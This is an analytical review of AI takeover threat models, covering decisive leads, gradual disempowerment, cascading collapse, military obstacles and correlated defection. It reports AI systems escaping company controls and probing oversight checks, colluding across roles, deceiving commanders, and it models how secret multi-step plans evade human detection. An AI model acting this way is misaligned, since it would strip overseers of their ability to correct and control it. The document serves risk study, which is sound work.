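In the review, Kokotajlo suggests, without giving a calculation, that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one corporation to achieve dominance. On the numbers above, 30% would be enough within a year if research ran at 100 times the old pace, but at 10 times the pace it would take ten years, which is longer than many people expect the takeoff to last. If the corporation's rivals were also hoarding their research, its in-house work would account for more than 30% of its own progress.

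All of this assumes that dominance requires a fixed number of extra discoveries. One reader suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo replied "maybe" and said he would like to see data on whether the lead needed for dominance, measured in years, has shrunk in proportion to the rising pace of discovery. Dominance could also depend on the ratio of discoveries. In the doubling example, the leader always has exactly twice as many discoveries as its rival, so it would never dominate if that required ten times as many.

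### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo still thought a gradual takeoff could end with one dominant actor. But he said the corrected argument came close to the opposite conclusion, because leads measured in clock time tend to shrink more when research is spread more widely.

Kokotajlo also found that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano said it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this takes. But he had doubts about smaller entities such as corporations. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictured AI systems taking over the company that owned them, and the company then taking over the US government from within rather than fighting the United States. It would do this through lobbying and activism improved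 by AI, and perhaps some underhand methods.

A company that takes this route largely avoids having to out-research the world first, because capturing a major power gives it that country's army, tax revenue and laboratories all at once. The ending would also be sudden, since control of a government can change hands much faster than a country can build a 30-year lead. The argument then depends on how easily AI could help someone capture a state, which the hoarding model doesn't address.

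Another surviving argument, suggested by a reader of the review, is that AI might speed up research much more than leaks, theft and spying, which depend on people. If everything became 100 times faster, a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a 100-year lead is today. If only research became faster, a one-year lead would be no harder to get than now but would be worth 100 years of research at today's pace. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Kokotajlo agreed that the difference in speed "probably" makes dominance more likely than in past periods of rapid growth, but he didn't know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. Slow leaks protect only the discoveries that the leader makes itself. If 90% of its progress comes from published work, rivals can use that 90% without stealing anything.

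### Whether a lead feeds itself or drains away

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone. If AI can do the work of people, a larger economy can build more AI workers and so grow faster, which means a country that starts ahead pulls further ahead.

Davidson then considered a version of the coalition objection based on trade. If the United States produced 25% of world output and stopped trading with everyone else, the other countries could form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. To avoid this, the leader would need to start with more than half of world output, which Davidson thought the United States might reach through its lead in AI. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Even then, the leader would have to stop others from copying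 its technology, which would take a large, coordinated effort and reduce its own companies' sales. He thought this might happen if, for example, a small group seized power in the leading country and made the effort deliberately.

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo answered that copying happens at human speed. If one country progresses at 100 times the normal rate, foreign engineers will still take months or years to reverse-engineer its products, and by then they will be obsolete. A six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary military progress. He added that once AI systems do the research, no human staff will know the secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too, and that copying should be easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues.

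They found that they had been imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo had in mind countries with no comparable AI, and he agreed that copying might speed up almost 100 times if those countries had comparable AI. Davidson conceded that if AI improved as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped to write, a rival six months behind might well be too slow. But he thought such a rival could still catch up if AI progress then levelled off and building factories and robots took many more years. Kokotajlo's reply therefore explains how a very large capability gap could last, but not how it arises while most research is public, which was the problem he had identified in 2021.

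In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a formal model of this question for RAND, a policy research organisation. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and computing hardware. A central parameter, λ, describes how the quality gap affects its own growth. If λ is negative, knowledge spreads and the gap tends to close. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI and the gap widens. Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms of ratios, so λ is zero in the doubling example above, where the leader always has twice as many discoveries.

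Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The leader's and follower's economies converged in about 20% of them, whether the leader's head start lasted 3 months or 24. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more severe. In runs where investment adjusted quickly, it raised the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years from 46% to 62%.

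The other 80% depends on the chosen range of λ, so it is not a forecast. Sytsma drew λ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made the technology gap self-reinforcing from the start in five eighths of the runs. Those runs account for 96% of the cases that reached a 100-fold income gap. The rest reached it with λ below zero, mostly because the leader spent its higher income on more hardware, so rivals may not catch up even when knowledge spreads.

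The model also gives little reason to expect a sudden ending. Even where AI improved itself, the 100-fold gap took about ten years to appear on average. The gap between the two economies would widen gradually, and only what the leader then did with its advantage could make the ending abrupt. Sytsma assumes that both sides keep control of their AI, so the model can't show whether the leader would be a government or an AI system that had escaped a government's control.

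By the time of his review, Kokotajlo was focusing less on one actor becoming dominant and more on points of no return. The catastrophe he then found most plausible was perhaps a version of the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, understood as a revolt.

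## The view that control erodes without a takeover

Mass defection and a decisive lead both end with someone or something taking control from humans. People could also lose control without anyone taking it or being able to say what day it happened. Christiano described an early version of this idea in the first part of *What failure looks like*. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, described it at greater length and gave it its usual name.

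### Getting what can be measured

Christiano compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her. A persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it improves performance on the first kind of task much faster than on the second. Similarly, it gets better at raising reported life satisfaction faster than at helping people live good lives, and at increasing wealth on paper faster than at increasing real control over resources.

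Institutions already rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. Profit is a tolerable proxy for value to customers as long as the easiest way to make money is to sell something good. When AI can search through far more strategies, it finds other ways to make money. Christiano expects companies to end up making most of their profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces would hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors would still own shares in very profitable companies, but when they tried to change the world with the money, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

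For a while people notice these problems and improve the proxies. Each repair requires someone to understand what went wrong, and that gets harder as the system grows more complex. Eventually people have to rely on trial and error for the repairs too, which requires its own measurable target. By then, millions of systems pursuing simple goals also oppose large reforms.

Christiano writes that there "may not be any discrete point" at which a consensus recognises the failure. There could still be a point of no return that nobody notices. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a while, and experts disagree in good faith about whether things are going wrong, since much of what the AI systems do resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. Many people sense a problem, but their movements for reform are poorly directed, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

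The AI in this story can be fairly well behaved. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to do things that people would rate as acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. One reader expected society to solve the problem by default, by using AI to improve human reasoning. Shulman thought the halfway state was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse the damage, and people who could no longer do that would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later, and said the first part was misleading in that respect. He had focused on the quiet period because that was the last chance to prevent the disaster. His story therefore supports an ending with no final event less strongly than it first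 appears to.

### Why institutions serve people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. An institution that treats people badly enough loses the labour and consent it needs. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions stop depending on people, which removes a pressure that nobody designed but that kept institutions roughly in line with human interests.

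A company that keeps people in a process pays more and moves more slowly than a rival that replaces them with AI, so even managers who dislike replacing people will do it. People first lose their wages and later their part in decisions, because waiting for a human to approve something also costs money.

A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep representing its citizens. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares it to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their people. A state with automated security forces also no longer depends on human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

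A set of beliefs that killed its followers or stopped them from working used to die out with those followers. Once AI systems do the work and produce most of what people read and watch, such beliefs can spread anyway.

People normally use their influence in one of these domains to correct problems in another. When wages fall they can vote for redistribution, and when the state ignores them they can organise. But a state that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to listen, and people find it harder to organise if AI systems shape what they believe and whom they talk to. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying and persuasion. People who try to repair a loss in one domain therefore have to work through another where AI has already weakened their influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that aligning each AI system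 with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

Feedback can also preserve a good situation. Tom Davidson asked why three domains that start out serving people would not keep each other doing so. The argument that control erodes therefore depends on a first push that the other domains fail to correct. Competition is the main candidate, because each company or country gains by replacing people even if all of them lose by it. One reply was that culture might change first, if people came to believe that handing power to AI quickly was good.

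The idea reached a general audience in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be much richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks until they can no longer steer the economy or the state. In the absolute form, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm.

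The first can happen quietly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people direct 90 units of spending, and AI systems direct 10 units towards things no human wants. Human-directed spending grows by 5% a year and AI-directed spending by 40%.

| Year | Directed by people | Directed by AI | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 115 | 54 | 68% |
| 10 | 147 | 289 | 34% |
| 15 | 187 | 1,556 | 11% |
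| 20 | 239 | 8,367 | 3% |

People get richer every year and finish with more than two and a half times what they started with. They lose their majority during the eighth year, but their own bank accounts don't change at that moment.

A relative loss becomes an absolute one if people and AI systems compete for something scarce. Suppose demand from AI for land and energy raises the price of food and heating by 15% a year. If incomes grow by 5% a year, after 20 years they will buy about a sixth as much food and heating. This could happen without an attack or any change in people's legal rights.

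The table assumes the most disputed step, that AI systems come to direct so much spending towards things nobody wants even though the systems would presumably have owners.

### Whether owners and leaders would lose power

Davidson made this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes. He accepts that people will stop earning wages. But if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies of them might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50%. Since few people own much capital, Davidson expects economic power to become very concentrated, but he sees no reason for humans to lose it.

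He makes a similar point about politics. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he reckons dozens of people control them. If AI is aligned, those people can ask truthful systems where events are heading, and they deal with one another often enough to make bargains that last. He doubts they would compete so fiercely that all of them lost power. He guessed that this outcome, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

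Kulveit replied that someone can have legal power without real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but now he has almost no say. Owners also depend on a state to enforce their property rights. Another participant added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. A single broken promise by the state therefore does far more harm if nobody can earn wages.

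A reader pointed out a weakness in the example of the monarchy. British kings lost their power largely through violence and the threat of it, which is closer to a takeover than to erosion. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully after seeing what happened to Louis XVI in France. The example still shows that a title can outlast the power behind it.

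Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks his argument holds even if AI does what its developers want and approve of, and handles conflicts between their wishes without egregious mistakes. Davidson says that in that case he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment. He also doubts that partial alignment could last. He argues that while control eroded over several years, companies would have millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. Systems that were aligned well enough would fix the remaining problems, and any that sabotaged the work would be the familiar kind of power-seeking AI.

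To test his own view, Davidson made the strongest case he could against it. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. Users prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells them unwelcome truths. People gradually come to think it acceptable for AI systems to pursue their own preferences. Eventually anyone who wants to keep up has to deploy systems that give their owner a little and divert more than 99% to their own ends. The owners keep their legal title, but the AI column in the table still grows. Davidson found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought changes on that scale unlikely.

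### Whether AI advisers would protect people

Davidson's objection relies heavily on truthful AI that warns people in time. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit addressed a generous version of this idea, in which every person has an AI representative loyal only to them. Companies and states would have representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human and a clever opponent can beat them. Kulveit expects a cheap AI model to lose against the most expensive one.

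He also expects companies to gain more from the change than individuals. A company's thinking is currently spread across many employees, who lose information and struggle to coordinate. AI systems working for one company could share everything, while representatives of millions of people with different aims would find it hard to act together. Individuals could therefore fall behind companies even as their tools improved. Kulveit says the effect of unequal AI bargaining power is unclear. His research group tried to study it by having AI systems negotiate, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. He concludes that representatives help a little, and that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

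One reader asked why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders. Kulveit's post doesn't really answer this. It explains how individuals could lose to companies, but if the shareholders remain in charge, the result is the concentration of power that Davidson already expects.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry that loyal assistants can harm other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulates an AI assistant that helps one person while a bystander shares the same environment. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and serve its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the environments, compared with 27% when the assistant tried to maximise its user's power to act. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Simple simulated environments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in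 a real economy, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the effect depends a good deal on what developers train assistants to do.

An adviser can also weaken the person it advises. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, says that deference disempowers people when it leaves them with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically theirs, but it does not treat deference as harmful in itself. If people disempowered in this way work with AI and still outcompete people working alone, important work could drift away from human values while a person continues to approve it.

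Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be very good, and that refusing might be a grave mistake. People who follow an AI's good advice keep control as long as they can stop following it, but they would lose control if they could never take the decisions back, even if they were happy with the result.

### Erosion that ends in a collapse

Writers often group Kasirzadeh's (2024) accumulative hypothesis with gradual disempowerment, but it ends very differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts it with a decisive hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills or permanently cripples humanity. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms slowly build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

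Her main scenario takes place in 2040 and combines several harms, none of them fatal by itself. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.

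An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, which hinders the recovery. Small errors in the AI systems that help run hospitals and communications grow worse under the strain. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts escalate into larger wars.

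A simple model of cascades shows why slow damage can produce a sudden collapse. Suppose each failure causes k further failures on average. As long as k is below 1, a single initial failure leads to this many failures in total:

1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can spread through the whole network. Distrust, poor security and economic weakness might each raise k only slightly. An attack that the world could absorb in 2030 might then bring it down in 2040.

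*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives a similar example on a small scale, the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Markets had taken years to move to automated high-frequency trading. Then one very large sell order set off further selling by algorithms, and almost $1 trillion of market value was lost within minutes. The crash is a good precedent for a sudden failure after slow automation, but share indices rebounded in less than half an hour, so it is a poor precedent for a permanent failure.

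Permanence is also the weakest part of Kasirzadeh's argument. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but the world recovered from the pandemic. Her scenario also lacks capable AI systems working to prevent recovery, which make mass defection so hard to reverse.

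Still, the scenario shows that a sudden ending doesn't require any AI system to seek power. The attackers could be human, and their attack leads to that ending because society is fragile. Gradual disempowerment can happen without an attack, and in its relative form, society keeps functioning and people may be richer than ever.

### Whether people would accept it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people in these scenarios are passive, whereas disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects further conflict between people whose living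 depends on AI and people it has displaced.

He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, and the Chinese government could control how companies deploy AI. Countries could therefore follow different paths, and some could reverse course. This is a reasonable objection to any account in which all countries follow the same path, although competition would put pressure on countries that restricted AI.

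The historical cases show that people resist, but not that they win. Jedlička himself notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes have worked better, but they work because employers need the labour that workers withhold, and gradual disempowerment begins with the loss of that need. People would have the most power to resist while institutions still needed their work, but they may also be getting richer during those years and have the least reason to object.

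## The view that gradual growth leaves rivals and governments able to resist

The machine-breakers and strikers in Jedlička's examples could only damage equipment or withhold their labour. In a gradual takeoff, people resisting a takeover could also use AI almost as good as the AI they were fighting, and they would still have governments and armies. Sceptics of a sudden loss of control think this would be enough to prevent one. Some argue from the balance of power among AI systems, and others from what is known about managing clever subordinates, running armies or getting AI agents to work reliably.

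### Opponents with similar AI

If AI improves smoothly and ideas spread, many companies and countries will have systems of similar strength. A system that tries to seize power will then face opponents nearly as well equipped as itself, so Christiano expects a lone misbehaving system to cause little trouble.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper that many superintelligent systems would probably be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new power-seeking system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, roughly a tenth will take humanity's side, and humans can form coalitions with some of the rest, as small states do with large ones. Their main worry is that the systems might fight long wars in which humans die as bystanders.

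On these assumptions, the chance that at least one of n systems is aligned is

1 − 0.9^n

This chance is 65% for 10 systems and over 99% for 50. But the formula holds only if each system's values are independent of the others'. If all 50 are copies of one model, or similar training gave them the same flaw, the chance stays at 10%.

Well-matched opponents are also no help if they are ready too late. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first system prepares an attack while a second, some way behind, prepares a defence. The first one wins if

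attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 40 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. A rival 30 days behind will finish its defence on day 50, ten days too late, while a rival 10 days behind will finish on day 30 and survive.

The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in this condition because a slower takeoff delays both systems equally. A five-year takeoff therefore gives no more protection than a five-month one unless it also shortens the lag. It may well do so when most research is public, as Kokotajlo found, but even a lead of a few weeks is enough for an attack that takes days. The balance of power protects people much better if defeating armed opponents takes years.

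The model also assumes that the two systems can't strike a deal. If they can, the defender might do better by joining the attack. An AI guarding a power grid, for example, might prefer a share of the attacker's gains to continued obedience. TakeoverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* sketches a takeover in which systems deployed in different roles work together. In the nineteenth century, the European powers divided most of Africa among themselves even while they kept one another in check.

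The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how a balance of power could survive without helping humans. An AI that captured one country would need different methods to capture others, because governments differ, and other AI systems could capture countries during the delay. Several AI rulers might then limit one another's power while humans controlled none of them.

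Whether opposing AI systems would collude depends mainly on their goals, but they could achieve less by colluding if people have delegated less to them. If humans still run the power grid and the army, AI systems would have to defeat them to take control, even if every system cooperated.

### Agents cleverer than their employers

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson replied to Christiano by using the economics of delegation to question whether clever AI systems would turn on people at all. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent. If the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call this extra income an agency rent.

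Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose an agent produces 100 units of value and keeps 10 as rent. If better agents produce 1,000 and keep 100, the amount left for the principal rises from 90 to 900. For better AI to leave people worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the gains. Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supported this. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them still tend to be limited.

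Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom. It isn't obvious that the child does worse by choosing a more capable adviser, and Hanson suspects the child does better. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence alone makes agents treacherous. But Hanson also lists conditions that do make agency problems worse, and several fit the world Christiano describes. One is that neither the principal nor other agents can see what an agent is doing, which is the case when people can judge AI only by its results. Another is that agents can coordinate easily, as copies of the same model might well be able to do.

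When asked about the criticism for *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Christiano denied that his scenario needs extremely high rents; modest rents could be enough. Hanson himself accepts that AI systems might save their earnings and eventually control most capital. Humans could gain from every transaction and still lose a later conflict with the systems they had enriched.

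In *And the AI would have got away with it too*, Stuart Armstrong adds that advisers sometimes depose child rulers, a kind of failure that economic models rarely include. One reader rightly answered that adult rulers lose their thrones too, so the example matters only if children lose theirs more often. Still, Hanson acknowledges that this literature doesn't usually model norms and laws, and a model that assumes enforcement is of little use for predicting the behavior of an agent strong enough to ignore the courts.

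Human agents have also always needed human society. A regent who overthrows a child king still needs farmers to feed him and soldiers to obey him, and he will eventually die. AI systems currently also depend on people to run the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that keep them working. That dependence shrinks as robots take over the work, so this reply to Hanson becomes stronger only as people delegate more.

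Hanson also thought it was too early to work on the problem, because researchers would later know far more about how powerful AI works. That argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, when companies widely deploy AI agents.

### From software to armed force

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that even an AI that did this would be a long way from ruling a country. Steckler once commanded a US military company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

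He argues that AI could take over militarily only if it wanted to seize power, was physically able to defeat or deter armies, and faced humans careless enough to let it. He grants the first condition for the sake of argument and considers three ways to meet the other two. AI could seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight.

**Seizing existing weapons.** The United States has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its military equipment has no internet connection, and people guard and operate it. Steckler says that pilots still fly most drones described as "AI-enabled", and that these drones use narrow AI rather than frontier models and need crews to launch them. An AI could take over the arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it.

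Steckler expects that to happen slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that competition might push humans out of military decisions, but that this would take decades.

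The best reply is that the obstacle is already shrinking. Steckler quotes Ajeya Cotra, who argues that AI agents could first gain control of an AI company and its future systems, and that armies might depend fully on those systems by then. He also cites a 2026 post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, which summarizes such scenarios. Holden Karnofsky's earlier *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) makes the general argument that sufficiently advanced AI could defeat the combined forces of humanity if it had that goal. Both Karnofsky and Steckler could be right, because Karnofsky was writing about future AI and Steckler mostly about today's army.

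Some of the change is visible. The charity Founders Pledge reports that the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026. The Pentagon has also offered $100 million in prizes for autonomous drone swarms that obey spoken orders, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones that their operators could not control attacked Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) says the drones' AI was looking for fuel canisters, but one drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians.

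Those drones could find and attack a target without human help, but nothing suggests they could have planned a revolt. Narrowly autonomous weapons are also not new. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Such weapons would matter more in a takeover if a more capable AI controlled their orders or software.

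An AI with access to the software updates of a large fleet wouldn't need to break into each machine. RAND warns that one update could turn millions of robots hostile, but says existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the risk. The risk also depends on how a military organises its machines. Common Dreams reports a dispute in the United States over whether one central command should run autonomous systems. Critics mostly fear that this would make the systems less useful in battle, but it could also reduce the number of targets an intruder would need to capture.

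An AI could obtain new weapons by building automated factories, taking over existing ones or persuading people to manufacture the weapons. Steckler argues that overcoming the physical bottlenecks would take a long time, during which the world would become more alert to AI risks. Humanoid robots that can handle weapons are still at an early stage. In May 2026 the company Foundation released a video of its humanoid robot loading a mortar, and Duncan (2026) notes in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that the robot moved gingerly.

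In a gradual takeoff, though, companies and governments would have their own reasons to build automated factories, and an AI could wait for them to finish. Extra time helps humans only if their precautions improve faster than their dependence on AI grows.

An AI might keep armies from fighting by threatening or deceiving leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or by gaining control of something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. According to the forum post on robotic infrastructure, an AI is unlikely to take direct control of nuclear weapons, because nuclear forces are very cautious and would fear hacking, but an AI that had already captured a country's government would get its nuclear weapons as well.

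The troops and equipment Steckler counts offer less protection if commanders are misinformed. The commentator Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, quotes a CNN report that an AI-assisted intelligence assessment falsely stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US aircraft were already in the air when human intelligence staff found the error. The system had made a mistake, and the case shows both this weakness and a working safeguard in human review. An AI that intended to deceive commanders would presumably try to get past that review. It would need them to rely on its reports, which requires much less delegation than giving it control of their weapons.

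Steckler accepts that each of these obstacles could be overcome by itself, but argues that they compound. If a takeover had to clear four independent obstacles, with a 50% chance at each, it would succeed about 6% of the time. However, the obstacles may not be independent, because one decision to automate an army could remove several at once. Also, only one of the three routes would have to work. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one would work would be about 27%.

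### Plans that need reliable agents

Every route also needs AI agents that can carry out a long plan. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that present agents are too unreliable for tasks such as running a criminal organisation for months without getting caught, or making themselves indispensable to officials and keeping a strategy going despite setbacks.

He points out that reported success rates can hide this weakness. If a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four. On a test of real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt and got five attempts in a row right 29% of the time. On a set of realistic office projects, the leading model met every requirement in only 3% of tasks.

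Companies respond by keeping agents under close supervision. Skorburg cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of the deployed agents they could measure took at most ten steps before a human intervened.

The tax figures are less reassuring than they look. If each attempt independently had a 78% chance of being right, all five would be right 0.78^5 = 29% of the time, which matches the result. This suggests the errors are more like random slips than fixed gaps in ability, and agents can catch random slips by comparing several attempts. If the right answers agreed with one another, a majority vote among five such attempts would be right about 93% of the time.

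Events in 2026 also showed that agents can sustain large operations online. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, which they solved. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) uses the run to argue for banning large swarms. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of the same name, agents began escaping OpenAI's controls in May and were hacking other companies by July. The public heard about it only at the end of July.

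One of those companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation which found that the agents were trying to learn about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran. Their judgment was poor, but they coordinated an attack and broke in. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day earlier, but OpenAI wasn't running them during the tests.

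So an agent's mistakes protect people only if somebody notices them. Suppose a secret plan has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and people notice a given mistake with probability d. If the agents can repair any mistake that nobody notices, the chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − e × d)^n

For a plan of 100 steps, this gives the following results.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | People notice every mistake | People notice 1 in 10 | People notice 1 in 100 |
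|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Making people ten times less likely to notice a mistake helps the agents exactly as much as making the agents ten times more reliable. If a human checked every few steps, even fairly good agents would probably get caught. Davenport thinks no person or team can keep track of more than about ten agents. If that is right, supervision gets worse as organisations delegate more work.

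Skorburg's argument still partly holds outside software and mathematics. He says progress has been much slower in politics and organisations, where success is harder to check and a failed attempt may alert opponents. But he accepts that the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably "won't stay open forever". He worries more about people handing over human work in ways they can't easily reverse.

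Greater reliability would also encourage those handovers. Skorburg describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo began with safety drivers in a small, sunny part of suburban Phoenix. Good performance there allowed it to expand, and driving on real roads gave it the data to improve. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. If military AI built up a similar record, commanders would have good reason to hand over more control. The obstacles that Steckler and Skorburg describe could then weaken at the same time.

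## Would separate AI systems turn at the same time?

As Christiano argues, an AI system that defects alone will probably fail, because the others will oppose it. People could therefore learn from each failure in turn, unless something causes the systems to defect at the same time.

### What could bring the defections together

The simplest mechanism, and the one Christiano's original post relies on most, is a common change in incentives. A war that makes a takeover more likely to succeed does so for every system at once, so the systems don't have to communicate. Ngo doubted that this would be enough. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but said this doesn't make such coups likely, because leaders have no strong way to coordinate and hold one another to a plan. Wei Dai replied that many military commanders became warlords in China's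 Warlord Era without especially strong coordination. On Wei Dai's account, today's leaders don't launch coups because they would gain little that they don't already have. The Chinese case suggests that a shared opportunity can be enough, but it is a poor precedent for a takeover within days, because the commanders divided a weak state over several years and fought one another.

Shared weights could have a similar effect. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a company may run thousands of copies with identical weights. These copies all have the same flaws, so a situation that leads one to defect will probably lead many others to do the same. Each copy can also predict the others fairly well by working out what it would do in their place. Models from different companies have different weights, but they may still share flaws if their developers trained them in similar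 ways.

Systems that can exchange messages could agree on a time to turn. They could also try to convince one another that it is time to act, as people do in a revolt. Imitation requires less coordination, since one system only has to see another break a rule and get away with it. Many copies of a system also work with the same material, such as one company's code or a popular website, and something in it could trigger bad behaviour in every copy that reads it.

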